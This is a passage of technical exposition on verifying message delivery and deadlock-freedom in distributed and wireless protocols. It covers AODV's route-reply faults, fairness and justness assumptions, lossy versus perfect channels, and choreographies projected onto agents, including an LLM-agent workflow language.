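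The formula allows a message to go undelivered if any link breaks, even one far from the message's path. In a fleet of a hundred robots where some link breaks every few seconds, it requires almost nothing. The guarantee is therefore weak, but it is a good test, since a protocol that violates it fails to deliver some message even when every existing link stays up.

### How AODV finds a route

AODV, the routing protocol that earlier sections used as an example, looks for a route only when a node needs one. Each node keeps a routing table with at most one entry per destination. The entry contains the next node on the route, the number of hops, and a *sequence number* that measures how fresh the information is. Suppose that s, a and d are in a line, and s has data for d:

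1. s broadcasts a route request. Node a receives it and records that s is one hop away.
2. a has no route to d, so it rebroadcasts the request. Node d records that it can reach s through a, in two hops.
3. d sends a route reply to a. Node a records that d is one hop away and passes the reply on to s.
4. s records that it can reach d through a, in two hops, and sends the data.

A node that already has a fresh enough route to d may answer the request itself. A node that detects a broken link sends an error message to its *precursors*, the neighbours listed in its table as relying on that link. A node replaces a valid entry only if the new information has a higher sequence number, or the same number and fewer hops.

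### The reply that goes no further

AODV does not satisfy the delivery formula. One cause is that a node forwards a route reply only if the reply changes its own routing table. The full report version of *A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* shows the consequence on the same line of three nodes, when a and s both want a route to d:

1. a broadcasts a request for d, which s and d receive.
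2. s has no route to d either, so it broadcasts a request of its own.
3. a still has no route to d, so it forwards the request from s.
4. d answers the request from a, and a records that d is one hop away.
5. d answers the request from s by sending a second reply to a. This reply has the same sequence number and hop count as the entry that a has just made. The table does not change, so a drops the reply.

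s never gets an answer, even though no link broke and no message was lost in radio transmission. An email to the mailing list of the group responsible for the standard had described the same fault on a line of four nodes in October 2004.

The standard allows s to repeat its request, which helps here because a now has a route and answers immediately. But s can repeat the request at most n times, and in a similar example on a line of n + 2 nodes, every repeat fails.

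In a different example, with four nodes, s never gets a route to d even if it repeats its request endlessly. Node a has a route to d, and the fourth node, b, requests a route to an unreachable node. When d forwards this request, a updates its entry for d and marks the sequence number as unknown. AODV does not let a node answer a request when the destination's sequence number is marked unknown, so a forwards any request from s for a route to d. The reply from d again matches a's entry in sequence number and hop count, so a drops it, and this happens each time s sends a request. Unlike the three-node failure, this example depends on one reading of an ambiguous passage in the standard.

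The outward half of the search works. Every node that receives a request either answers it or forwards it, so if no link breaks, some node eventually sends a reply. The fault is only in how the reply travels back. A model checker can find such faults without a human guessing where to look. In *Modelling and Analysis of AODV in UPPAAL*, Fehnker, van Glabbeek and colleagues (2015) automatically located several known problems in two small topologies.

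Fixing one kind of message loss can cause another. The full report proposes changes to AODV, including one to how nodes forward replies, and proves that the changed versions never form routing loops. For the successor protocol AODVv2, however, Fokkink and van Glabbeek report that a fix for lost route requests caused the loss of both requests and replies.

### When the formula itself is too strict

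A failed property does not always mean a faulty protocol. Suppose s has a route to d through a. The link between a and d breaks, and d comes into direct range of s. A client then submits a packet for d at s. The routing table at s still points to a, so s sends the packet there, and a has to drop it. From the submission onward, there was a path from s to d and no link broke, so the formula is false. According to the full report, this is normal behaviour for a routing protocol, because the software above it can send the packet again.

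The report therefore weakens the property to cover only clients that keep trying:

G((connected\*(oip, dip) ∧ GF(oip:newpkt(d, dip))) ⇒ F(dip:deliver(d) ∨ disconnect(\*, \*)))

In linear temporal logic, G means "always" and F means "eventually", so GF means that the client submits the packet infinitely often. In the example, a sends s an error message after the first failure. The next copy of the packet makes s search for a new route, and s finds the direct link.

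AODV fails this version as well, but partly because of a shortcoming in the model. If a link break destroys a route reply, the node that requested the route waits forever, because the model has no clock and so no timeout. The report fixes this by assuming that a node with packets waiting and no route will eventually be due to send another request.

Even with that assumption, AODV fails. The four-node example still applies, and there is another in which s does find a route. Node d once searched for a route to b, and its request gave both a and s a route back to d. The link between a and d then breaks, although s can still reach d another way. Each time the client submits the packet, s sends it to a, which drops it. Node a would normally report the broken link, but its list of precursors for this route is empty, so it has no neighbour to notify. Every later packet from s to d is lost in the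 same way.

### Why the model assumes that links lose nothing

These failures all occur in a model where every node in range receives every broadcast. Under the lossy rule, no protocol can satisfy the delivery formula, because every message may be lost. A verifier would therefore get the same answer for AODV as for a perfect protocol.

*A Process Algebra for Wireless Mesh Networks* defends loss-free links by arguing that if delivery fails when the radio is perfect, the cause must lie in the protocol. This argument is sound for failures, because a lossy model still contains all the loss-free runs, including the one in which node a drops the reply. It is weaker for successes, because a proof of delivery over loss-free links does not cover what happens when a radio loses a message, as the laptops in the field experiment often did.

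Newer proofs depend on the same assumption. *Can you keep a secret?* (2026) presents a protocol that delivers messages in an order consistent with cause and effect by making senders hold some of them back. A sender can release a held message only after receiving acknowledgements for earlier ones. The proof that every message is eventually sent assumes a reliable network, where every acknowledgement arrives. If the network were unreliable, one lost acknowledgement could block the sender forever unless another mechanism recovered it.

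### Two nodes that talk forever

Loss-free links are still not enough to prove delivery. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (van Glabbeek, 2019) gives an example in which nodes 1 and 2 are in range of each other, as are nodes 3 and 4, but neither pair can hear the other. Node 1 has a message for node 2. Nodes 3 and 4 exchange messages forever, as they would in the toy forwarding protocol if they kept passing on a message for an absent node.

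A transition system records one step at a time, so it contains an infinite run in which every step belongs to node 3 or node 4. In that run node 1 never sends, so delivery fails even though no link breaks. In reality, activity between nodes 3 and 4 cannot stop node 1 from transmitting. The verifier needs an assumption that rules out this run, and there are three main candidates.

*Progress* is the assumption that whenever the environment cannot block some possible step, the system eventually takes a step, though not necessarily that one. Hardly any liveness property holds without this assumption, and verifiers usually make it implicitly. It is too weak here because the system keeps taking steps but never the one needed for delivery.

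*Justness* applies the idea to the parts of the system. A run is just if, whenever a step t is possible and the environment cannot block it, the run later contains t or another step that uses something t needs, such as an agent. Node 1's broadcast needs only node 1, since no receiver can block it. The chatter does not involve node 1, so the run is unjust and does not count.

*Fairness* is about choices that come up repeatedly. *Weak fairness*, which SPIN can assume, guarantees that a task eventually happens only if it stays possible. *Strong fairness* guarantees this if the task becomes possible infinitely often, even with interruptions. Both would also rule out the chatter. The strongest version, *full fairness*, treats a liveness property as true whenever the good outcome remains reachable from every state the system can reach.

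### Why fairness proves too much

In a model where links can appear at any moment, a packet can always still arrive. Assuming full fairness, one can therefore prove that every packet arrives, even if there is no path when the client submits it and even if links keep breaking. One could also prove that a message reaches a robot that has driven away for good. The server in the earlier example that may throw away its answers would pass verification too, because the client could still get a reply from every state.

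The table shows whether a message is certain to arrive under each assumption. The links lose nothing.

| Situation | Progress | Justness | Full fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 has a message for node 2 while nodes 3 and 4 talk | no | yes | yes |
| One node chooses repeatedly between sending this message and talking to someone else | no | no | yes |
| The destination is out of range and might come back | no | no | yes |

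Justness gives the sensible answer in each row. A single node may choose the other conversation every time, so a designer should not count on the message being sent.

The first two rows can have the same transition system, with a loop for the chatter and one step for the message, and differ only in whether separate agents take those steps. Van Glabbeek gives such a pair of small programs, one with two independent processes and one with a single process that chooses between the steps. Standard process calculi treat the two programs as equivalent, so a verifier who reasons up to that equivalence proves either too much about the single process or too little about the independent ones.

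The best argument for fairness is probabilistic. If each attempt has some fixed chance of success, endless attempts succeed with probability 1. In *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) proved that for finite models this is equivalent to full fairness. But the chance may not stay fixed. If a robot is driving away, and successive attempts to reach it succeed with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the probability that all of them fail is about 0.58, even though each one could succeed. In a model without probabilities, this robot is indistinguishable from one that stays nearby.

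Some protocols need a fairness assumption. The *alternating bit protocol* sends messages over an unreliable channel, repeating each one until an acknowledgement arrives. If the channel may lose every message, no such protocol can guarantee delivery, so verification would fail whether or not the protocol's logic contained mistakes. *Refinement Proofs in Rust Using Ghost Locks* (2023) explicitly assumes that a message a node sends repeatedly eventually gets through, which serves the same purpose as the fair-lossy link described earlier. *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for agents that communicate by handshakes. It assumes that any exchange for which both sides are ready eventually happens. That would be a strong assumption for a busy server with many clients, unless the server takes turns.

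A safer policy is to assume justness everywhere and fairness only for particular choices that the designer controls. The AODV model has three such assumptions:

- A node that always has packets for a destination and a valid route there eventually sends one.
- A node that always has packets for a destination but no valid route, and is due to ask for one, eventually broadcasts a request.
- A node whose queue of incoming messages is never empty eventually handles a message.

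These requirements apply to the software inside a node, and an implementer can meet them. For example, the node can start all the route searches it needs, send its waiting packets, handle a fixed number of incoming messages, and then repeat the cycle.

Van Glabbeek listed proving packet delivery for suitable wireless routing protocols as an open problem. It seems to have still been open in 2025. Fokkink and van Glabbeek's account of the work on AWN, the calculus used for the AODV model, includes proofs of loop freedom and precise specifications of other routing protocols, but no proof that any of them delivers packets. Such a proof would need a protocol without AODV's faults, as well as justness and suitable local assumptions.

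### Estimating the probability of delivery

A proof of delivery covers every run, but a designer may be content to know that 99 percent of packets arrive. *Statistical model checking* estimates this percentage. A tool assigns probabilities to the model's choices, generates many random runs, checks the property on each, and reports the fraction that satisfy it. Each run has to end, so the property needs a limit, such as "the packet arrives within ten seconds".

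The number of runs depends on the accuracy required. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, N runs are enough to estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error, if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, this gives 738 runs, and for 1 percentage point it gives 18,445. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network, although each run takes longer on a larger one. In the line of three robots where each link works with probability 0.9, the probability of delivery at the first attempt is 0.81, so about 598 of 738 runs should deliver the message. If the sender can make three independent attempts, the probability of delivery rises to 0.993.

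Fokkink and van Glabbeek describe several studies that used UPPAAL SMC, a statistical model checker for systems with clocks. The method appeared able to handle networks of up to a hundred nodes. AODV performed better than AODVv2 on static networks of five nodes, but AODVv2 was significantly better on a 4 × 3 grid with wraparound edges and lossy links. AODVv2 does better on the larger network because its messages collect information about the nodes they pass through, and this information is of little use in a tiny network. The ranking of two protocols can therefore depend on the size and shape of the test network.

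Another comparison, on a 3 × 3 grid, tested AODVv2 after its designers had changed it to remove routing loops. The old version performed significantly better, especially when many messages were lost. A change that ensures a safety property can therefore make delivery less likely. Another study estimated the probability of packet delivery for AODV and two other routing protocols, OLSR and B.A.T.M.A.N., on several nine-node topologies with different rates of link failure.

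Like simulation, the method easily misses rare faults, and its estimates are only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If losses come in bursts, three quick attempts are not independent, and the true figure is below 99.3 percent.

### Delivered, but does anyone know?

Even guaranteed delivery does not give the sender and receiver the same information. The standard illustration is the *coordinated attack* problem, also called the two generals problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on opposite sides of a valley. They will win only if they attack together, so neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may be captured on the way.

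General A sends "attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B does not know whether the acknowledgement got through. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that each successful trip adds one level of knowledge. No number of trips produces *common knowledge*, in which both generals know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

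Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, used this idea to explain an impossibility result that Yemini and Cohen had already proved. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the explanation in two steps. First, in any correct protocol for the problem, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, if communication is not guaranteed, messages can't create common knowledge that would not have existed without them. So no correct protocol allows the generals to attack.

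The result also has a direct proof. Suppose two robots hold the ends of a glass panel that will break unless they lift it at the same moment, and suppose that neither lifts if no message arrives. Take a run of a correct protocol in which both lift after k messages have arrived. Change the run so that the last of these messages and any sent later are lost. The sender of that last message receives the same messages as before, so it still lifts. Because the protocol is correct, the other robot must lift too. Both robots therefore lift in a run where only k − 1 messages arrive. Repeating the argument k times gives a run in which both lift although no message has arrived, which contradicts the assumption.

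The argument also holds if the last message is late rather than lost. If the network can delay it until after the lift, neither robot can tell in time whether it is lost or late. A network can therefore deliver every message eventually, satisfying the delivery formula on every run, and still not allow the robots to lift together safely. A known maximum delay would help, but expressing one requires a model with time.

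A handshake or a ReCiPe multicast hides this difficulty. If both robots receive the lift signal in the same step, a verifier can easily prove that they lift together. The proof is correct for the model, but no exchange of unreliable radio messages can implement that step.

Most tasks need less than common knowledge. Suppose A sends a job to B and keeps a copy until B acknowledges it. If the acknowledgement gets lost, A sends the job again, and B recognises the job's identifier and ignores the duplicate. A needs to receive only one acknowledgement to know that B has the job and delete its copy. If every acknowledgement is lost, A keeps resending the job forever, but B has had it since the first copy arrived.

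## Deadlock: when agents wait for one another

A *deadlock* is a reachable state in which agents with work left wait on one another and none can proceed. An agent that sends a job once and then waits has no step to take until a message arrives, whereas an agent that keeps resending the job can always take a step. If the agent that should send the message is itself waiting for the first, neither will ever move.

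The standard model for studying deadlock is the *communicating finite-state machine*. Brand and Zafiropulo's *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (1983) gives each agent a finite set of local states, and each ordered pair of agents an error-free first-in-first-out queue of unlimited length. A joint state is a pair (q, w), where q lists the local state of every agent and w lists the contents of every queue. An agent never has to wait to send a message, but it can take the message at the front of an incoming queue only if it has a rule for that message in its current local state.

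Brand and Zafiropulo left the queues unlimited because the real limit may be too large to help the analysis, and because the same protocol has to work over queues of different sizes.

### A request that crosses an alarm

In their example, a user sends a request to a server and waits for the answer *done*. While the server is idle, it may detect a fault in itself, send *alarm* and wait for an acknowledgement. Each exchange works on its own, but the two can overlap. If the user sends a request just as the server sends *alarm*, the user gets *alarm* while waiting for *done*, the server gets the request while waiting for an acknowledgement, and neither has a rule for the message it received.

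The system can deadlock if each side is changed to accept the unexpected message and go on waiting. Every message that can arrive then has a rule, but both queues can be empty while the user waits for *done* and the server waits for an acknowledgement.

In a better version, a waiting user responds to the alarm by acknowledging it and giving up on its request, and the server discards the request. No run of this version deadlocks. However, the request and the alarm can cross again on every later attempt. Each round takes six steps and returns both agents to their starting states with empty queues, so the system can run forever without serving any request.

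### Deadlock and similar failures

| Name | What happens |
|---|---|
| Termination | Every agent has finished and every queue is empty |
| Global deadlock | No agent in the system can take a step, and some have work left |
| Partial deadlock | Some agents wait on one another forever while others carry on |
| Unspecified reception | An agent is waiting, but has no rule for the message at the front of the queue |
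| Orphan message | Every agent has finished, but a message remains in a queue |
| Livelock | Agents keep taking steps forever, but none gets its work done |
| Starvation | One agent waits forever while others get their work done |

Published definitions of deadlock differ, and *Systems of of Communicating Finite State Machines and related properties* (2019) compares several. The narrowest requires every queue to be empty and every agent to be waiting for a message. If a charging station has finished its program while a robot is still waiting for a message from it, the system is not deadlocked in this sense, because the station isn't waiting. The *progress* property rules out this situation by requiring every reachable state either to allow another step or to have all agents finished. A system that has progress and leaves no orphan messages is *strongly deadlock-free*.

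Even strong deadlock-freedom allows a partial deadlock. If two robots wait for each other while a third broadcasts its position forever, the system always has a next step, even though the first two are stuck.

### Two messages each way

Suppose A and B each send two messages to the other and then receive two. There is one queue in each direction, and a sender waits if its queue is full.

- With handshakes, both agents want to send and neither is ready to receive, so they deadlock in the starting state.
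- With queues that hold one message, each agent sends once and then waits for room. Every run deadlocks after two steps.
- With queues that hold two messages, both agents complete their sends and then receive. The system has 19 reachable states, and the only one with no way out is the one where both have finished.

Only one of the queues needs room for two messages. If A can store both of its messages, it can go on to receive, which lets B finish sending and start receiving. With n messages each way, at least one queue needs room for n.

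If both agents receive first, they deadlock whatever the queue capacity, because neither ever sends a message. If A sends first and B receives first, the exchange completes even without queues.

Programmers meet this problem in MPI (the Message Passing Interface), the standard library for parallel scientific computing. Netlib's *Buffering and Safety* gives an example that always deadlocks, in which two processes both receive first. MPI Forum's *Semantics of Point-to-Point Communication* explains that when both send first, the program can complete only if the system stores at least one of the two messages. The programmer may not know whether it will. *Modeling Wildcard-Free MPI Programs for Verification* (Siegel and Avrunin, 2005) points out that the available storage can change unpredictably while a program runs. A program can therefore pass every test on one machine and hang on another.

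Siegel and Avrunin proved a theorem about programs in which every receive names its sender. If such a program can deadlock with some amount of storage, it can also deadlock when every message is a handshake. A verifier can therefore check the handshake model alone, which has far fewer states. If it finds that the program cannot deadlock there, the program cannot deadlock with any amount of storage.

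The theorem fails if an agent can receive from any sender. Suppose A sends a message to B and then one to C, and C sends a message to B once it has received A's. B takes one message from anyone and then waits for one from C. With handshakes, the first message B takes must be A's, because A cannot send to C until B has received A's message. With queues, C's message may reach B first. B then waits forever for a second message from C while A's message stays in the queue, so adding storage creates a deadlock in this case.

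| Program | Handshake | Queues of one | Queues of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both send first | deadlocks | deadlocks | completes |
| A and B both receive first | deadlocks | deadlocks | deadlocks |
| A sends first, B receives first | completes | completes | completes |
| B receives from anyone, then from C | completes | may deadlock | may deadlock |

So a claim that a program is deadlock-free is incomplete without a description of how its messages travel. In the section on blocking, for example, whether the two broadcasting nodes got stuck depended on what a busy receiver did. MPI Forum's *Correctness* therefore requires programs that mix group operations with ordinary sends to order their operations to avoid deadlock, even if every operation makes its participants wait for one another.

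### Finding a deadlock, or proving there is none

A model checker finds a global deadlock as it did in the client and server example, by reaching an unfinished state from which no agent can move and printing the path to it. For A and B, whose queues hold one message each, the path is "A sends, B sends".

A deadlock check depends on which states count as finished. A server waiting for its next request has no step to take when all its clients are done, although nothing is wrong. In SPIN, the modeller marks such a state with a label that begins with "end", and the tool does not report it as a deadlock.

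Partial deadlock and starvation each need their own property. To detect partial deadlock, the verifier can check that, in every reachable state, each agent either has finished or can move again on some run. To detect starvation, it can check that every waiting agent is eventually served, and the result depends on assumptions such as justness.

One can prove that a system has no deadlock by numbering its messages so that every agent handles its own messages, both sends and receives, in increasing order. The sender and receiver of the lowest-numbered message not yet exchanged have both dealt with all their earlier messages, so they are ready and the handshake can happen. The system therefore never gets stuck before the last message. The argument works for any number of agents.

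When A and B both send first, no such numbering exists, because A's program requires A's messages to have lower numbers than B's, and B's program requires the opposite. If B receives first, A's messages can be numbered 1 and 2, and B's can be numbered 3 and 4.

A fixed numbering does not suit agents that choose what to send as they go. Designers can instead describe the whole exchange first. *A Theory of Formal Choreographic Languages* (Barbanera, Lanese and Tuosto, 2023) gives conditions on such a description that guarantee deadlock-freedom.

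### Why no algorithm works for unlimited queues

A checker that searches every state will finish only if there are finitely many, and unlimited queues can make the number of states infinite. Brand and Zafiropulo showed that deadlock is *undecidable* for communicating finite-state machines with unlimited queues, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every such system whether it can deadlock.

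The idea of the proof is to use a queue as the tape of a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts. Two agents can imitate any Turing machine as follows:

1. The messages in the queues represent the cells of the tape in order, followed by an end marker. One message also records the machine's state, which shows where its head is.
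2. Agent B sends every message it receives straight back to A, so the tape keeps circulating.
3. Agent A copies each cell as it comes past, except near the head, where it applies the machine's rule. Suppose the tape is 1 0 1, the head is on the 0 in state *q*, and the rule says to write 1, move right and enter state *r*. After one pass the tape is 1 1 1, with the head on the last cell in state *r*.
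4. If the head moves past the end of the tape, A sends an extra blank cell. The queue has to be able to grow for this to work every time.
5. If the machine halts, A takes the remaining messages without passing them on, and then waits for another. B is waiting too, so the system deadlocks.

The two agents deadlock exactly when the Turing machine halts. An algorithm that detected every deadlock without false alarms would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

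Any run that leads to a deadlock is finite, so its queues never exceed some length k. Suresh and Yoshida (2025) note in *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems* that, for every k, the set of states reachable with queues no longer than k is finite and computable. A checker that tries k = 1, 2, 3, … will therefore find any deadlock that exists, given enough time. If none exists, it may search forever, and a user who stops it at k = 10 knows only that runs with shorter queues cannot deadlock.

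### Limiting how the queues fill up

The simplest way to make the problem decidable is to bound the queues, because the system then has finitely many states and can be searched exhaustively. Many protocols are bounded without any enforced limit. In the user and server example as first designed, no queue ever holds more than one message. But Brand and Zafiropulo also found that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system is bounded.

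An algorithm can decide whether two machines can deadlock if only one of their queues can grow without limit. The machines' own behavior must keep the other queue bounded, because sends in this model never wait. The result doesn't hold for three machines, because the third can relay messages around the unbounded queue.

Another restriction is *half-duplex* communication, in which at least one of the two queues between a pair of agents is always empty. *Towards Generalised Half-Duplex Systems* (Di Giusto, Germerie Guizouarn and Lozes, 2021) compares it to a conversation by walkie-talkie. The queues can still be arbitrarily long. For example, P can send Q a list of any length, one item at a time, and Q can acknowledge it after receiving the last item.

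This helps because an agent with messages waiting cannot send until it has taken them all. One can therefore reorder any run so that each receive comes immediately after its send, without changing the order of either agent's own actions. The run then looks like a series of handshakes, possibly followed by some uncollected messages. For two machines, Gérard Cécé and Alain Finkel proved that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the system is half-duplex and, if it is, whether it satisfies progress. The user and server are not half-duplex, because the request and the alarm can be in transit at the same time.

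With three machines, requiring each pair to be half-duplex is not enough, because the three can still simulate a Turing machine. Di Giusto and colleagues instead require that every run can be reordered so that each receive immediately follows its send, and call such systems *greedy*. For a fixed number of machines, checking whether a system is greedy takes polynomial time, and if it is, checking progress does too. *Comparing Channel Restrictions of Communicating State Machines, High-level Message Sequence Charts* (Stutz and Zufferey, 2022) lists a more general problem, model checking of temporal logic, as undecidable even for two half-duplex machines.

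Faults can also break the restriction. In an example by Suresh and Yoshida, a sender transmits data followed by *end*, and the receiver then acknowledges. If the network corrupts a data message into *end*, the receiver acknowledges while the sender is still sending, and both queues fill. Suresh and Yoshida relaxed the definition of greedy systems, which they call RSC, to allow for lost, corrupted and reordered messages. Checking whether a system meets the relaxed definition is no harder than checking the original.

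### Why lossy queues are easier

Unreliable queues make deadlock easier to verify. *Verifying Programs with Unreliable Channels* (Abdulla and Jonsson, 1996) gives an algorithm that decides whether a system can reach a given state when its queues have unlimited length and may lose any message at any time. A global deadlock is a state where the queues are empty and the unfinished agents are all waiting to receive. There are finitely many such states, so the algorithm can check them all.

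The algorithm works backwards from the bad state, looking for a path to the start. Suppose a failure occurs if a robot in local state s receives *halt*. The algorithm records the state in which the robot is in s and the queue holds only *halt*. It does not need to record the queue *go*, *halt* or the queue *go*, *go*, *halt*, because losing messages can turn either into the recorded one. In general, it discards any state that differs from a recorded one only by having extra messages in its queues. Higman's theorem guarantees that this leaves finitely many states to record, so the search ends.

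The Turing machine construction also fails when channels can lose messages, because a tape that can lose cells is not reliable memory. Cécé, Finkel and Purushothaman Iyer (1996) titled their paper on this surprising result *Unreliable Channels are Easier to Verify Than Perfect Channels*, where "easier" means only that an algorithm exists. Abdulla and Jonsson could not determine the algorithm's complexity, although it handled some simplified protocols in reasonable time. *Verifying Lossy Channel Systems has Nonprimitive Recursive Complexity* (Schnoebelen, 2002) showed that the worst-case time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The complexity is much lower for machines without nested loops, for which *On Flat Lossy Channel Machines* (Schnoebelen, 2021) showed that reachability is NP-complete.

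A system that never deadlocks with lossy queues never deadlocks with perfect ones either, because the lossy model, like the lossy broadcast rule, allows every loss-free run. If the perfect system can get stuck, the lossy one can reach the same local states and then lose whatever is left in the queues, which is a deadlock. The reverse does not hold, and a protocol that never resends will usually fail a test for deadlock with lossy queues. In Suresh and Yoshida's example, losing *end* leaves the receiver waiting for more data and the sender waiting for an acknowledgement. Some liveness questions remain undecidable with lossy queues, including whether a protocol eventually delivers its messages over a link that is not permanently broken.

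Real systems often combine reliable and unreliable links. *Mixing lossy and perfect fifo channels* (Chambart and Schnoebelen, 2008) classifies every network layout by whether reachability is decidable. Reachability is decidable if P sends to Q over one reliable and one lossy queue and Q cannot reply, but adding a second lossy queue from P to Q makes it undecidable.

Their proof uses *Post's correspondence problem*. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, makes the first words joined together spell the same thing as the second words. For the pairs (a, baa), (ab, aa) and (bba, bb), the sequence 3, 2, 3, 1 gives bbaabbbaa both ways. No algorithm can decide this for every list. P guesses a sequence and sends the first words over one lossy queue and the second words over the other, while Q repeatedly takes the same letter from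 both. This alone is not enough, because two different words can match after losing letters. So P also sends one tally mark per letter over the reliable queue, and Q takes two marks for each matching pair of letters. If any letter is lost, some marks are left over. Q can therefore empty all three queues only if P guessed a solution, and an algorithm that decided whether Q can empty them would solve Post's problem.

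## Writing the whole exchange first and deriving each agent's part

The checks so far start from finished agents and look for a state in which they are stuck. A designer can instead write the whole exchange as one program and let a tool derive each agent's part from it. This derivation, called *projection*, turns a line such as "A sends m to B" into a send in A's program and a receive in B's, and adds nothing to any other agent's. Projection cannot produce two agents that both send first, as in the earlier deadlock, because every line that makes A send also makes B receive.

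### Charts, choreographies and session types

In a *message sequence chart*, each agent is a vertical line and each message is an arrow from one line to another. The International Telecommunication Union maintains a standard for these charts. One chart shows one run, so designers combine charts to describe alternatives and loops.

A *choreography* is a program for the whole system, including its computations. *Step in Tine* (2026) explains that a compiler generates each process's code from the choreography, so the system is deadlock-free by design. The paper also adds a way for running processes to start new ones, which ReCiPe and R-CHECK lack.

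A *multiparty session type* describes only the order and kinds of messages. Projecting it gives each agent a local type, against which a type checker can compare the agent's code. Li, Hou and Yoshida (2026), in *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, use an example from machine learning. An aggregator collects updates from two clients, p and q, and then sends a standard or a weighted result to a model store m. Its local type is

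μt. p?upd_p . q?upd_q . ⊕{m!std . t, m!wtd . t}

As before, ? marks a receive and ! marks a send. The symbol ⊕ marks a choice that the aggregator makes, and the exchange restarts from μt wherever t appears.

### Learning which branch another agent chose

Separate agents cannot carry out some global descriptions. Suppose the description requires C to send n to D only after A has sent m to B. C and D cannot tell when A's message has arrived, so they cannot keep to the order.

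Choices cause more trouble, because projection can add runs that the description excludes. In an example by Barbanera and colleagues, Carol asks Alice to work, or Bob, or first Alice and then Bob. Alice then gossips with Bob unless Carol has asked both of them. When Carol asks only Bob, Alice gossips without having heard from anyone, so her projected program must let her do so. The projected system therefore also lets Alice gossip before Carol has asked anybody, and even when Carol asks both of them.

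Barbanera and colleagues proved exactly when projection adds no runs that the description does not allow. Roughly, if the two agents in an interaction cannot tell two runs apart, the description must allow the interaction after both runs or neither. For deadlock-freedom and related properties they use a separate condition, *branch-awareness*, which requires each agent to be able to tell apart any runs in which it should behave differently.

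Protocols usually meet such conditions by having the agent that makes the choice announce it. In the process language of *Now It Compiles! Certified Automatic Repair of Uncompilable Protocols* (2023), a process can send another the label *left* or *right*, and the receiver has a separate behaviour for each. Standard projection for session types also accepts an agent that receives no announcement, as long as its behaviour is consistent across the branches. Otherwise, the projection is undefined and the designer has to rewrite the protocol.

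Proofs that projection is faithful are long, and several groups now check them by machine. *Mechanizing Choreographic Programs and Hoare Logic with State Transformers* (2026) proves that the projected network can match every step of the choreography, and that the choreography can match every step of the network. *Mech* (2026) shows how deadlock-freedom follows. An unfinished choreography always has a next step, so the projected network has one too.

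### A language in which every choice has an owner

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, designed a language for which projection never fails. They had systems of language-model agents in mind, and their Python implementation is called ZipperGen. A global workflow is built from five constructs:

- *msg* A(x) → B(y): A sends x, and B stores it as y.
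- *act* A: y = f(x): A computes something alone. The function f can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a human decision, and the theory treats it as a black box.
- P₁; P₂: one workflow followed by another.
- *if* c@B *then* P *else* Q: B alone evaluates the condition c.
- *while* c@B *do* P *exit* Q: B alone decides whether to go round again.

The annotation @B makes B the owner of the choice. When a tool projects an *if*, the owner evaluates the condition and sends *true* or *false* to every other agent that appears in either branch. Each of them waits for this *control message* and then takes the same branch. Agents that appear in neither branch receive no message and do nothing. Control messages carry a tag that ordinary data cannot have, so no agent can mistake one for the other.

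### The planner, the reviewer and the executor

In their main example, a Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the Planner sends it to a human Reviewer, who sends a critique to an Orchestrator. In either case, the Planner also sends the plan to an Executor, who carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator, who writes a summary. Projection gives four local programs:

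| Agent | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan. If it needs review, send *true* to Reviewer and Orchestrator, then the plan to Reviewer. Otherwise, send *false* to both and record that there was no review. Then send the plan to Executor. |
| Reviewer | Receive the decision from Planner. If it is *true*, receive the plan, review it and send the critique to Orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to Orchestrator. |
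| Orchestrator | Receive the decision from Planner. If it is *true*, receive the critique. Then receive the result from Executor and write the summary. |

The Orchestrator needs the control message because the Reviewer and the Executor work at the same time, and the Executor may finish before the Reviewer has opened the plan. An Orchestrator that took whichever message came first would then hold a result without knowing whether a critique was coming. FIFO channels do not help, because the result and the critique come from different senders. With the control message, the Orchestrator knows to leave the result in its queue until the critique arrives.

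The example also shows how a well-coordinated workflow can be unsafe. The Executor does not wait for the review, so it may have already carried out the plan by the time the Reviewer finds it dangerous. Projection preserves this behavior because the workflow specifies it. To make execution depend on the review, the designer must have the Reviewer send an approval that the Executor waits for before starting. Writing the execution after the review is not enough, since in this language P₁; P₂ orders only each agent's own steps. The language also accepts A → B followed by C → D for this reason, because the workflow allows the two in either order.

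The loop needs control messages for a simpler reason. Suppose A keeps tossing a coin while it comes up heads, and B has to perform one step for each toss:

while heads@A do { act A: heads = toss(); act B: b = step() } exit { }

Only A sees the result of each toss, and the workflow contains no message to B, so A has to send B something extra for B to take the right number of steps. Projection makes A send *true* at the start of every round and *false* when the loop ends. If the loop runs three times, B receives *true*, *true*, *true*, *false* and takes three steps. A could instead send B the total at the end, but then B would have to wait until A had finished.

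### What the proofs cover

Bollig and colleagues proved two results and checked both in the proof assistant Lean. First, the projected programs and the global workflow have the same complete runs once the control messages are removed. Second, the projected programs are deadlock-free, meaning that every partial run can be extended to a complete one.

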